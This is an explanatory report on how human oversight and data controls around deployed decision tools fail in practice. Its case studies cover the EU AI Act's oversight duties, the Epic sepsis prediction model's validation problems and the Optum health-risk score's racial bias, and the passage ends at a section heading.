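# Why deployed AI systems fail under nominal human oversight and data controls

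## What human oversight and data controls are meant to do

Hospitals, insurers, shops and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or shape decisions about people. As safeguards, they commonly check the data, test the system before launch, let a person overrule it and monitor its performance afterwards. *Human oversight* is any arrangement in which a person can check, stop or reverse what an AI system does, such as a nurse deciding whether to act on a computer's alarm or a recruiter picking candidates after software has ranked them. A *data control* is a rule or check meant to keep the data that a system learns from or acts on accurate and suitable.

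Human oversight and data controls can be in place without affecting outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors EU institutions' use of personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions, rather than being a formality or "symbolic gesture". Oversight is *nominal* when it formally exists but the people responsible for it lack the time, information, skill, authority or incentive to change outcomes.

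Sources define "oversight" and "control" differently. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs, and "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. Regulators tend to use "oversight" for live intervention as well. The wider sense suits the cases that follow, where a reviewer might have stopped a single bad decision or noticed a pattern of them months later.

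### The safeguards in order

The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for AI. Its *General FAQ* lists the subjects to be covered, which are a fair summary of the usual safeguards. They include accuracy, human oversight, logging and the quality of datasets, which come first in the life of a system.

Most of these systems learn from past examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's blood tests, with a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Developers can check whether the records are accurate and whether the people in them resemble the people the system will be used on. They also need to check whether the label measures the outcome that matters. When that outcome is missing from the records, developers often use a *proxy label* in its place, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. A proxy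 can be poor even if every entry in the dataset is correct, so checking the data for errors will not catch this problem.

A finished system also needs sound data. Even a good model will give a bad answer about an applicant if it is given someone else's file. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, and makes the deployer partly responsible for the data. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 26(4), which requires deployers who control the input data to keep them relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

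The next step is validation, which means testing a model on cases it did not learn from. Developers usually start by holding back some of their own records. That test is weak evidence of how the model will perform in other hospitals or shops, where the patients, cameras and record-keeping differ. *External validation* is a test by people other than the developer, on data from sites other than those where the model was built. *Local validation* uses data from the site that will adopt the model. In a *silent trial*, the site runs the model on live data without showing its output to the people who would act on it. This can show how many alerts a ward would receive in an ordinary week, but not what the staff would do with them. Finding that out requires comparing results with and without the system in real use, ideally in a randomised trial, which assigns people to one or the other by chance.

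Three measures recur in validation reports:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a system flags.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases.
- *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.8, the model ranks the pair correctly four times in five.

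AUROC measures only how well a system ranks cases. Before the system can raise alerts, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. That choice determines both the sensitivity and the number of false alarms. With a lower threshold, the system catches more true cases and interrupts people more often.

Some human reviewers must approve each output before it takes effect, while others see only the cases that the system flags or that somebody appeals. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Two well-known tendencies lead reviewers to stop weighing the evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence points against it. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to warnings when most of them are false, which leads reviewers to dismiss valid warnings too.

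Monitoring after launch is the last safeguard. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, audit a sample of decisions and look for root causes after a failure. The sample should include negative outcomes as well as positive ones, because a list of alerts leaves out the cases the system missed.

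Override rates are hard to interpret by themselves, because a rate near zero could equally mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. One remedy on the EDPS list is to plant simulated errors where they harm nobody, then measure how many the operators catch and how fast. Another is to test operators from time to time without the system's help.

None of the four safeguards can replace another, although organisations may act as if they could. The EDPS warns that a deployer who expects people to catch errors may test the system too little before launch. In its view, a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm is not ready for use.

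### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A review step can create a lot of work. Suppose a chain of shops runs face recognition on 1,000,000 shoppers, 100 of whom are on a watchlist of known shoplifters. The system has a sensitivity of 90%. Its false-match rate, the share of people not on the list whom it wrongly matches to someone on it, is 0.1%.

The system flags 90 of the 100 people on the list. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 innocent shoppers. Staff therefore receive some 1,090 alerts, and the PPV is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%. In general terms:

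PPV = (sensitivity × share of true cases) ÷ (sensitivity × share of true cases + false-match rate × share of non-cases)

The PPV is low mainly because the *base rate*, the share of true cases, is low. If 10,000 of the million shoppers were on the list, the same system would produce 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, for a PPV of 90%. With only 100 people on the list, even cutting the false-match rate to a tenth would still leave slightly more false alerts than true ones.

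None of this shows up in the figures a vendor is likely to advertise. The system gives the right answer for 99.9% of shoppers, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right for 99.99%. Its AUROC would be at least about 0.9, whether the shops contain a hundred shoplifters or ten thousand, because AUROC always compares one true case with one non-case. A result from one site may not carry over to another, partly because PPV falls wherever the condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and the false-match rate hold steady.

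If one person checks each alert for two minutes, going through all 1,090 takes about 36 hours, close to a full working week. If the manager allows only 30 seconds each, the job takes nine hours, but the reviewer can do little more than glance at each alert. The reviewer also learns from experience that about eleven alerts in twelve are wrong. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unseen would be right 92% of the time but catch no one, while one who trusted every alert would confront about 1,000 innocent people. Even a careful reviewer can't catch the ten listed shoppers whom the system missed, because they never generate an alert.

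### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is a prominent example of a legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, insurance, medicine and policing. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

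For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In the invented shops, this second check would add little time if the first reviewer had already rejected most of the false matches, but it would double the 36 hours if both reviewers looked at every match.

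The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider must determine suitable oversight measures and either build them in or leave them for the deployer to carry out, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at a 2025 research seminar documented in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. Under Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

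None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days beforehand. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these include recruitment, biometrics, and pricing in life and health insurance. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the duties will start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate provisions apply to public authorities. Some tools now in use may therefore stay outside Article 14 for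 years.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a company has trained its reviewers and installed a stop button. But a company could meet every item on the checklist without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors, which has to be tested empirically.

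### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and an incentive to use them. Oversight is nominal when any one of these is missing, because the others cannot make up for it. For example, a skilled doctor with plenty of time cannot change the outcome if the employer forbids disagreeing with the AI system.

The list draws heavily on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which holds that an effective overseer must meet four conditions: power to affect the system or its results, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. The paper does not list time and competence as separate conditions, but treats time pressure as something that undermines knowledge and sometimes power, and competence as something that makes the other conditions more likely. Listing both separately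 is more convenient for studying actual deployments, since an investigator can count minutes per case and look up qualifications. Self-control fits the shorter list less neatly. It covers the overseer whose mind wanders because the work is dull, a problem that depends partly on hours and workload and partly on how the employer designs the job.

*Information* must include evidence about the case that does not come from the system, so that the reviewer has something to compare the score with. Explanations of the output help less than they appear to. The EDPS points out that they tend to clarify a system's routine behaviour and may not reveal its limits in the unusual cases where a reviewer is most needed. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first also tend to notice evidence that agrees with it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest letting people form a view before they see the output.

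*Time* is the easiest condition to measure and probably the easiest to take away, because organisations often buy these systems to speed things up. The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and assigning no other tasks during oversight work.

*Competence* means understanding both the subject and the tool. In the Basque Country, police and judges used a tool that scored the risk of severe violence by a partner. They knew their own professions, but according to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them without critical evaluation.

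*Authority* can fail even where the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal right to change the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. The advisers were also short of time and training. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options".

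*Incentive* is the condition least likely to show on an organisation chart. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to stop them. But their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, according to the EDPS, and many employees passed them on without proper review. Smaller frictions can also make approval the easier choice, such as requiring a reviewer to write a report after each override but not after each approval.

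These conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the stakes. Articles 14 and 26(2) expressly cover information, competence and authority, but not time or incentives, unless "support" is read to include them.

Under the UK's data protection rules, a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, even if a person nominally reviews it, and this triggers extra safeguards. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, says a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Similarly, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that under draft European Commission guidance, a hiring tool can still count as high-risk when a human formally makes the final decision, because the classification depends on the tool's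 actual influence.

### How the cases were chosen

The eight cases that follow come from clinical, consumer and hiring use: a sepsis alarm in American hospitals, a health-risk score, insurance denials signed by doctors, breast screening in Sweden, face recognition in shops, a ChatGPT update, hiring tools, and New York City's audit law for such tools. Each had a documented safeguard. The Swedish screening was studied in a published trial, and each of the other cases led to a public investigation or a *post-mortem*, an account of a failure and why the safeguards missed it. For each case, later evidence bears on whether the safeguard or its repair worked.

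Cases selected on these grounds are mostly failures, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. Investigators mostly turn up after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Deployments in which a reviewer quietly corrected the errors rarely produce a public file, and neither do failures that nobody detected. These two gaps bias the set in opposite directions, and the cases don't show which bias is larger. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that human review can remain nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, but it also gives no estimate of how common this is.

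Detailed cases better show how a particular safeguard missed an error, and whether the people involved could have known. The Swedish programme, which held up in a randomised trial, serves as the comparison. Its success shows that a deployment with human review can work, but does not by itself show which features made the difference.

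## The Epic sepsis model: hospital alerts adopted before outside testing

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a news summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Doctors often recognise sepsis late because common signs such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count also fit other conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

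Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program in that software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs come from the patient's record and include vital signs, laboratory results and medication. MedCity News (2021) reported that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and that each hospital chooses the score at which it raises an alert.

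*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert in two Houston emergency departments as a pop-up that interrupted a doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. The clinician then had to judge whether the patient looked septic and whether to order tests or antibiotics. Epic's head of nursing explained the reasoning behind the alert in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, saying that clinicians look after several patients at once and may not see a pattern developing, while the software checks for changes continuously.

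This is nominally strong oversight, because a trained professional can examine the patient and is free to ignore the alert. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that clinicians will often recognise septic patients without the model, and that its purpose is to identify early the harder cases they might have missed. By that standard, an alert is useful only if it gives clinicians new information while they can still act on it.

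### The 2021 Michigan study

Independent tests of the model were scarce until June 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%), using criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

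The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, according to the count in Mind Matters (2021), a commentary site. It missed 1,709 of the septic patients and so caught 843, which gives the two main results:

Sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

PPV = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

The Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in outside testing. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

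The low PPV is only partly due to sepsis being rare. Sepsis was hundreds of times more common in this hospital than listed shoplifters were in the previous section's hypothetical shops. But the model also flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis, compared with a false-match rate of 0.1% in the shops. Overall, 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and among those flagged the figure was only 12%.

Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, Healthcare Innovation reported. The model also flagged 183 septic patients whom clinicians had not treated in time, the group the alert was meant to find. It produced about 38 alerts for each of these patients.

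Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The objection does not apply to the AUROC, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

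### A label taken from hospital bills

Singh traced much of the gap to how Epic had labeled sepsis cases. Epic had trained the model to predict which patients a hospital would later bill for sepsis. Billing practice differs between hospitals and between departments, so two equally ill patients can get different labels. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

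A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise it. Patients the doctors missed may never be recorded as cases. "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing," Singh told the news site STAT, as quoted in Tech Brew (2021). Billing codes are a proxy label, like the spending data behind the health-risk score in the next section.

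In Singh's view, the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. This kind of fault is hard for a company to find internally, because a model tested on held-back records with the same label can predict bills well and still be poor at identifying which patients are falling ill.

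### Predictors that carried the doctors' own suspicion

The model's inputs made the problem worse because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Those orders go into the record, the score rises, and the alert reaches a doctor who has already acted. Researchers call this *label leakage*, meaning that the prediction uses information that exists only because someone has already recognised the outcome.

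Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this. They took 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest version kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

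| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The strictest window is also the most relevant, because in 85% of the septic hospitalisations clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers kept only scores from before the blood culture, but 0.61 when they used fluids as the cut-off. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a culture order is a better sign of suspected sepsis than an order for fluids.

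Another possible explanation for the drop is that the record holds less data early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. To test this explanation, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell in the strictest window, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less data therefore probably explains some of the drop and leakage the rest, though the study covers only one hospital.

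Leakage undermines the human check as well as the model, because the score partly reflects the reviewer's own decisions. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees a high sepsis score may mistake the score for an independent opinion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the data encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

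### Adoption without local validation

Epic's main reply to the 2021 study was that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that, as it told Tech Brew, organisations "need to do before deployment". By this account, a safeguard existed and hospitals were responsible for carrying it out. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without internal validation.

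Local testing was especially important for this model because its accuracy varied so much between hospitals and was lower at those that would have most use for a good alarm. A study of several hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

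The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not vetted the model either. The agency first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from a different company, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. By then, Epic's model had been on the market for six years.

New hospitals still adopted the Epic sepsis model after the Michigan study. Harris Health, the public system that runs the two Houston emergency departments, switched on version 1 in December 2022, about eighteen months after the study came out and a month after Epic had released a replacement. Ostermayer and colleagues analysed the 145,885 emergency visits of the following year. Only 7.6% of the alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, the window Epic recommended, and the model caught 14.7% of the cases that arose in that window. Over the whole hospital stay, the positive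 predictive value was higher, at 31%, as was the sensitivity, at about 41%. But among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Hospitals may also have had a financial reason to adopt Epic's tools quickly. STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The programme was still running in 2026, when a Louisiana health system received a $755,000 grant through it, according to Becker's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

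The payments are real, but their influence on hospitals' adoption of the sepsis model is uncertain. The current grants reward many things, including ease of use, data analytics, infrastructure and keeping software up to date. Neither report gives the amount any hospital earned for the sepsis model, or identifies a hospital that would have turned the model down without the payment. Still, a hospital that earns credit for switching on a tool has less reason to spend months testing it first.

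### Too many alerts

At Michigan the model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have had to assess eight people to find one with sepsis. Alerts can also repeat, because the software updates the score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

The ratio was worse before clinicians acted, when an alert could have helped. The PPV in that period was 5%, so staff would have faced 19 false alerts for each true one. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% might reasonably balance better decisions against alert fatigue. They also note other harms, such as unnecessary antibiotics and attention diverted from septic patients whom the model had not flagged.

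The false-alert rates make alert fatigue likely, but it is less clear how much fatigue the model caused. Although the Michigan and Houston researchers both warn of it, in their 2024 papers they did not measure how often clinicians dismissed alerts or how long they spent on each one.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and changed most of what critics had criticized. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its training label is based on *Sepsis-3*, not a billing code. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data.

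The new label still depends partly on clinicians' decisions. Researchers identify a suspected infection by looking for a culture order together with antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated still counts as a patient without sepsis. The model's inputs also still include medication, according to Dutta and colleagues.

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own records. To compare the sites fairly, they found the cutoff score at each one that would identify 60% of septic patients.

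| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score | Septic cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

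Version 2 was a clear improvement on version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also largely passed the test that version 1 had failed. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

The table also shows why a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a higher PPV either. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis is far more common.

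The last column qualifies the 60% figure. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour of care until a complete blood count comes back, because they are unreliable before then. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

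The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff were already receiving alerts from version 1.

### A silent trial in Massachusetts

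A silent trial avoids this problem because clinicians never see the scores. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, ran one before deciding whether to use version 2. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own cases from 2023, then used it to score patients from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores for 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays with three official definitions of sepsis.

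The choice of sepsis definition changed the results considerably. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition that Medicare uses to grade hospitals, 1.2% had it and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, the figures were 2.0% and 0.85. A hospital could therefore correctly report three different levels of accuracy for the same model and patients, depending on the definition it used.

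Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the threshold with the best balance caught 82% of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. But it flagged 21% of all patients, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis. No threshold raised that share above 50%.

Over two-thirds of the patients in the trial went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Such patients are comparatively easy to tell apart from very sick ones, which probably raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

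The researchers also repeated Kamran's test. Excluding scores generated after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order made little or no difference, so the worst of the leakage seems to be gone. Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may still rely on early signs that clinicians suspect sepsis, or it may have too little data at that point.

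### Counting alerts instead of patients

Most of these AUROCs use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. But clinicians see many scores per patient, any of which can interrupt them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and per-score evaluation on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where version 2 was running silently.

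With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. The researchers then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Measured this way, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

They also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one has fired. This lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silences a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the load on staff, and in their own simulation it cut the number of alerts substantially. Muting can therefore reduce alerts and still lower the AUROC, which suggests that a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

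Tufts used the general version of the model, without local retraining. At the four systems that had retrained it, the comparable score-by-score AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Retraining may account for much of that gap, though the hospitals and analysis methods also differed.

### Which version hospitals are using

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Their results were less favourable than those from the tests of version 2. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model's average AUROC as 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, that the four-system study had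 since validated the current one, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise locally.

The reply is fair about version 2, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before the large tests came out. But Epic told Wong and colleagues that in that month, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. This was nearly three years after version 2 came out and four years after the Michigan study. Hospitals are switching, as three months earlier Epic had counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. For those that have yet to switch, the older and worse results are still the relevant ones.

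Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, is a useful comparison. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system, to see whether it would work away from the academic centre that built it. Wong and colleagues note that the AUROCs reported for Sepsis Watch and two other research models are generally higher than those of Epic's version 2, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different patients with different rates of sepsis. Epic's model has the practical advantage of coming with records software that hospitals already own.

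### What is known about patients

An accurate sepsis alert can save lives only if treatment starts sooner as a result. Even a mediocre alert may help if it reaches someone who has time to act.

The best evidence in the model's favour comes from a randomised trial of the original model in MetroHealth's emergency department. In one group, doctors and pharmacists saw the alert. In the other, the alert was hidden and patients received standard care. Patients in the first group got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, argued that the critical studies had tested the score in isolation, which is not how hospitals use it. The trial supports the combination of the score and the staff response, but it can't separate the score's contribution from the pharmacist's.

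Staff who have introduced the alert elsewhere argue similarly in AJMC, a managed-care journal, that validation studies test a model in isolation, while its benefit depends on the people and process around it. They have a point, but a good process might achieve as much or more with a better alert, or with none.

Epic's own claims are based on weaker study designs. In 2021 it cited a 22% fall in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health and a 7% fall in sepsis deaths at Yale. In 2024 it told Becker's Hospital Review that the model had cut patients' odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got them antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because a campaign against sepsis leads doctors to diagnose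 milder cases.

An example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. After it introduces an alert, doctors also diagnose 50 mild cases, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The same 20 people die, now out of 150, so the odds of death fall by 38% even though the alert has saved no one. A before-and-after study can't rule out that the reported improvement arose this way, though the example doesn't prove that it did.

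Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which septic patients got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used version 1 of the Epic sepsis model.

Even the timing of version 2's label is open to question. The survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the Massachusetts trial, the median warning came 3.4 hours before patients met that definition, so a typical correct alert there might arrive after many clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

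Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 was designed to measure its effect on deaths, and both call for research that does. Such research is now harder to do. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

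## A health-risk score that measured spending instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, was one of the largest such products, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Its risk score predicted the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. The score used spending as a proxy label for illness, much as Epic's first model used hospital bills as a proxy for sepsis.

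The score's developers had excluded race from its inputs, and the Society of Actuaries had tested its accuracy alongside nine other widely used tools. Doctors at the hospital where researchers later examined the score also reviewed patients for the programme. None of these safeguards revealed that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

### The 2019 study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, reported the problem in *Science* in October 2019. According to a *Nature* news story in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the researchers came across it while studying care-management programmes, when routine statistical checks showed that Black patients generally had lower scores than equally sick White patients.

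The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The team had the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and each patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get all of this, because vendors tend to keep their software secret, but this health system had bought the product and gave the researchers access, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*.

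The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for its programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

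Costs, however, were similar for the two groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. Anyone who tested the score against costs, which it was designed to predict, would have found it about equally accurate for both groups.

Reviewers who counted how many Black patients were selected would also have been reassured. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically selected, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients'. But they also had 58% more chronic conditions on average, so a programme that selected patients by illness would have included more of them.

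To estimate how many more Black patients would be selected on the basis of illness, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients nearest the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly, so the 46.5% figure measures the disparity and doesn't predict what a better score would achieve.

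### How an accurate cost forecast understated illness

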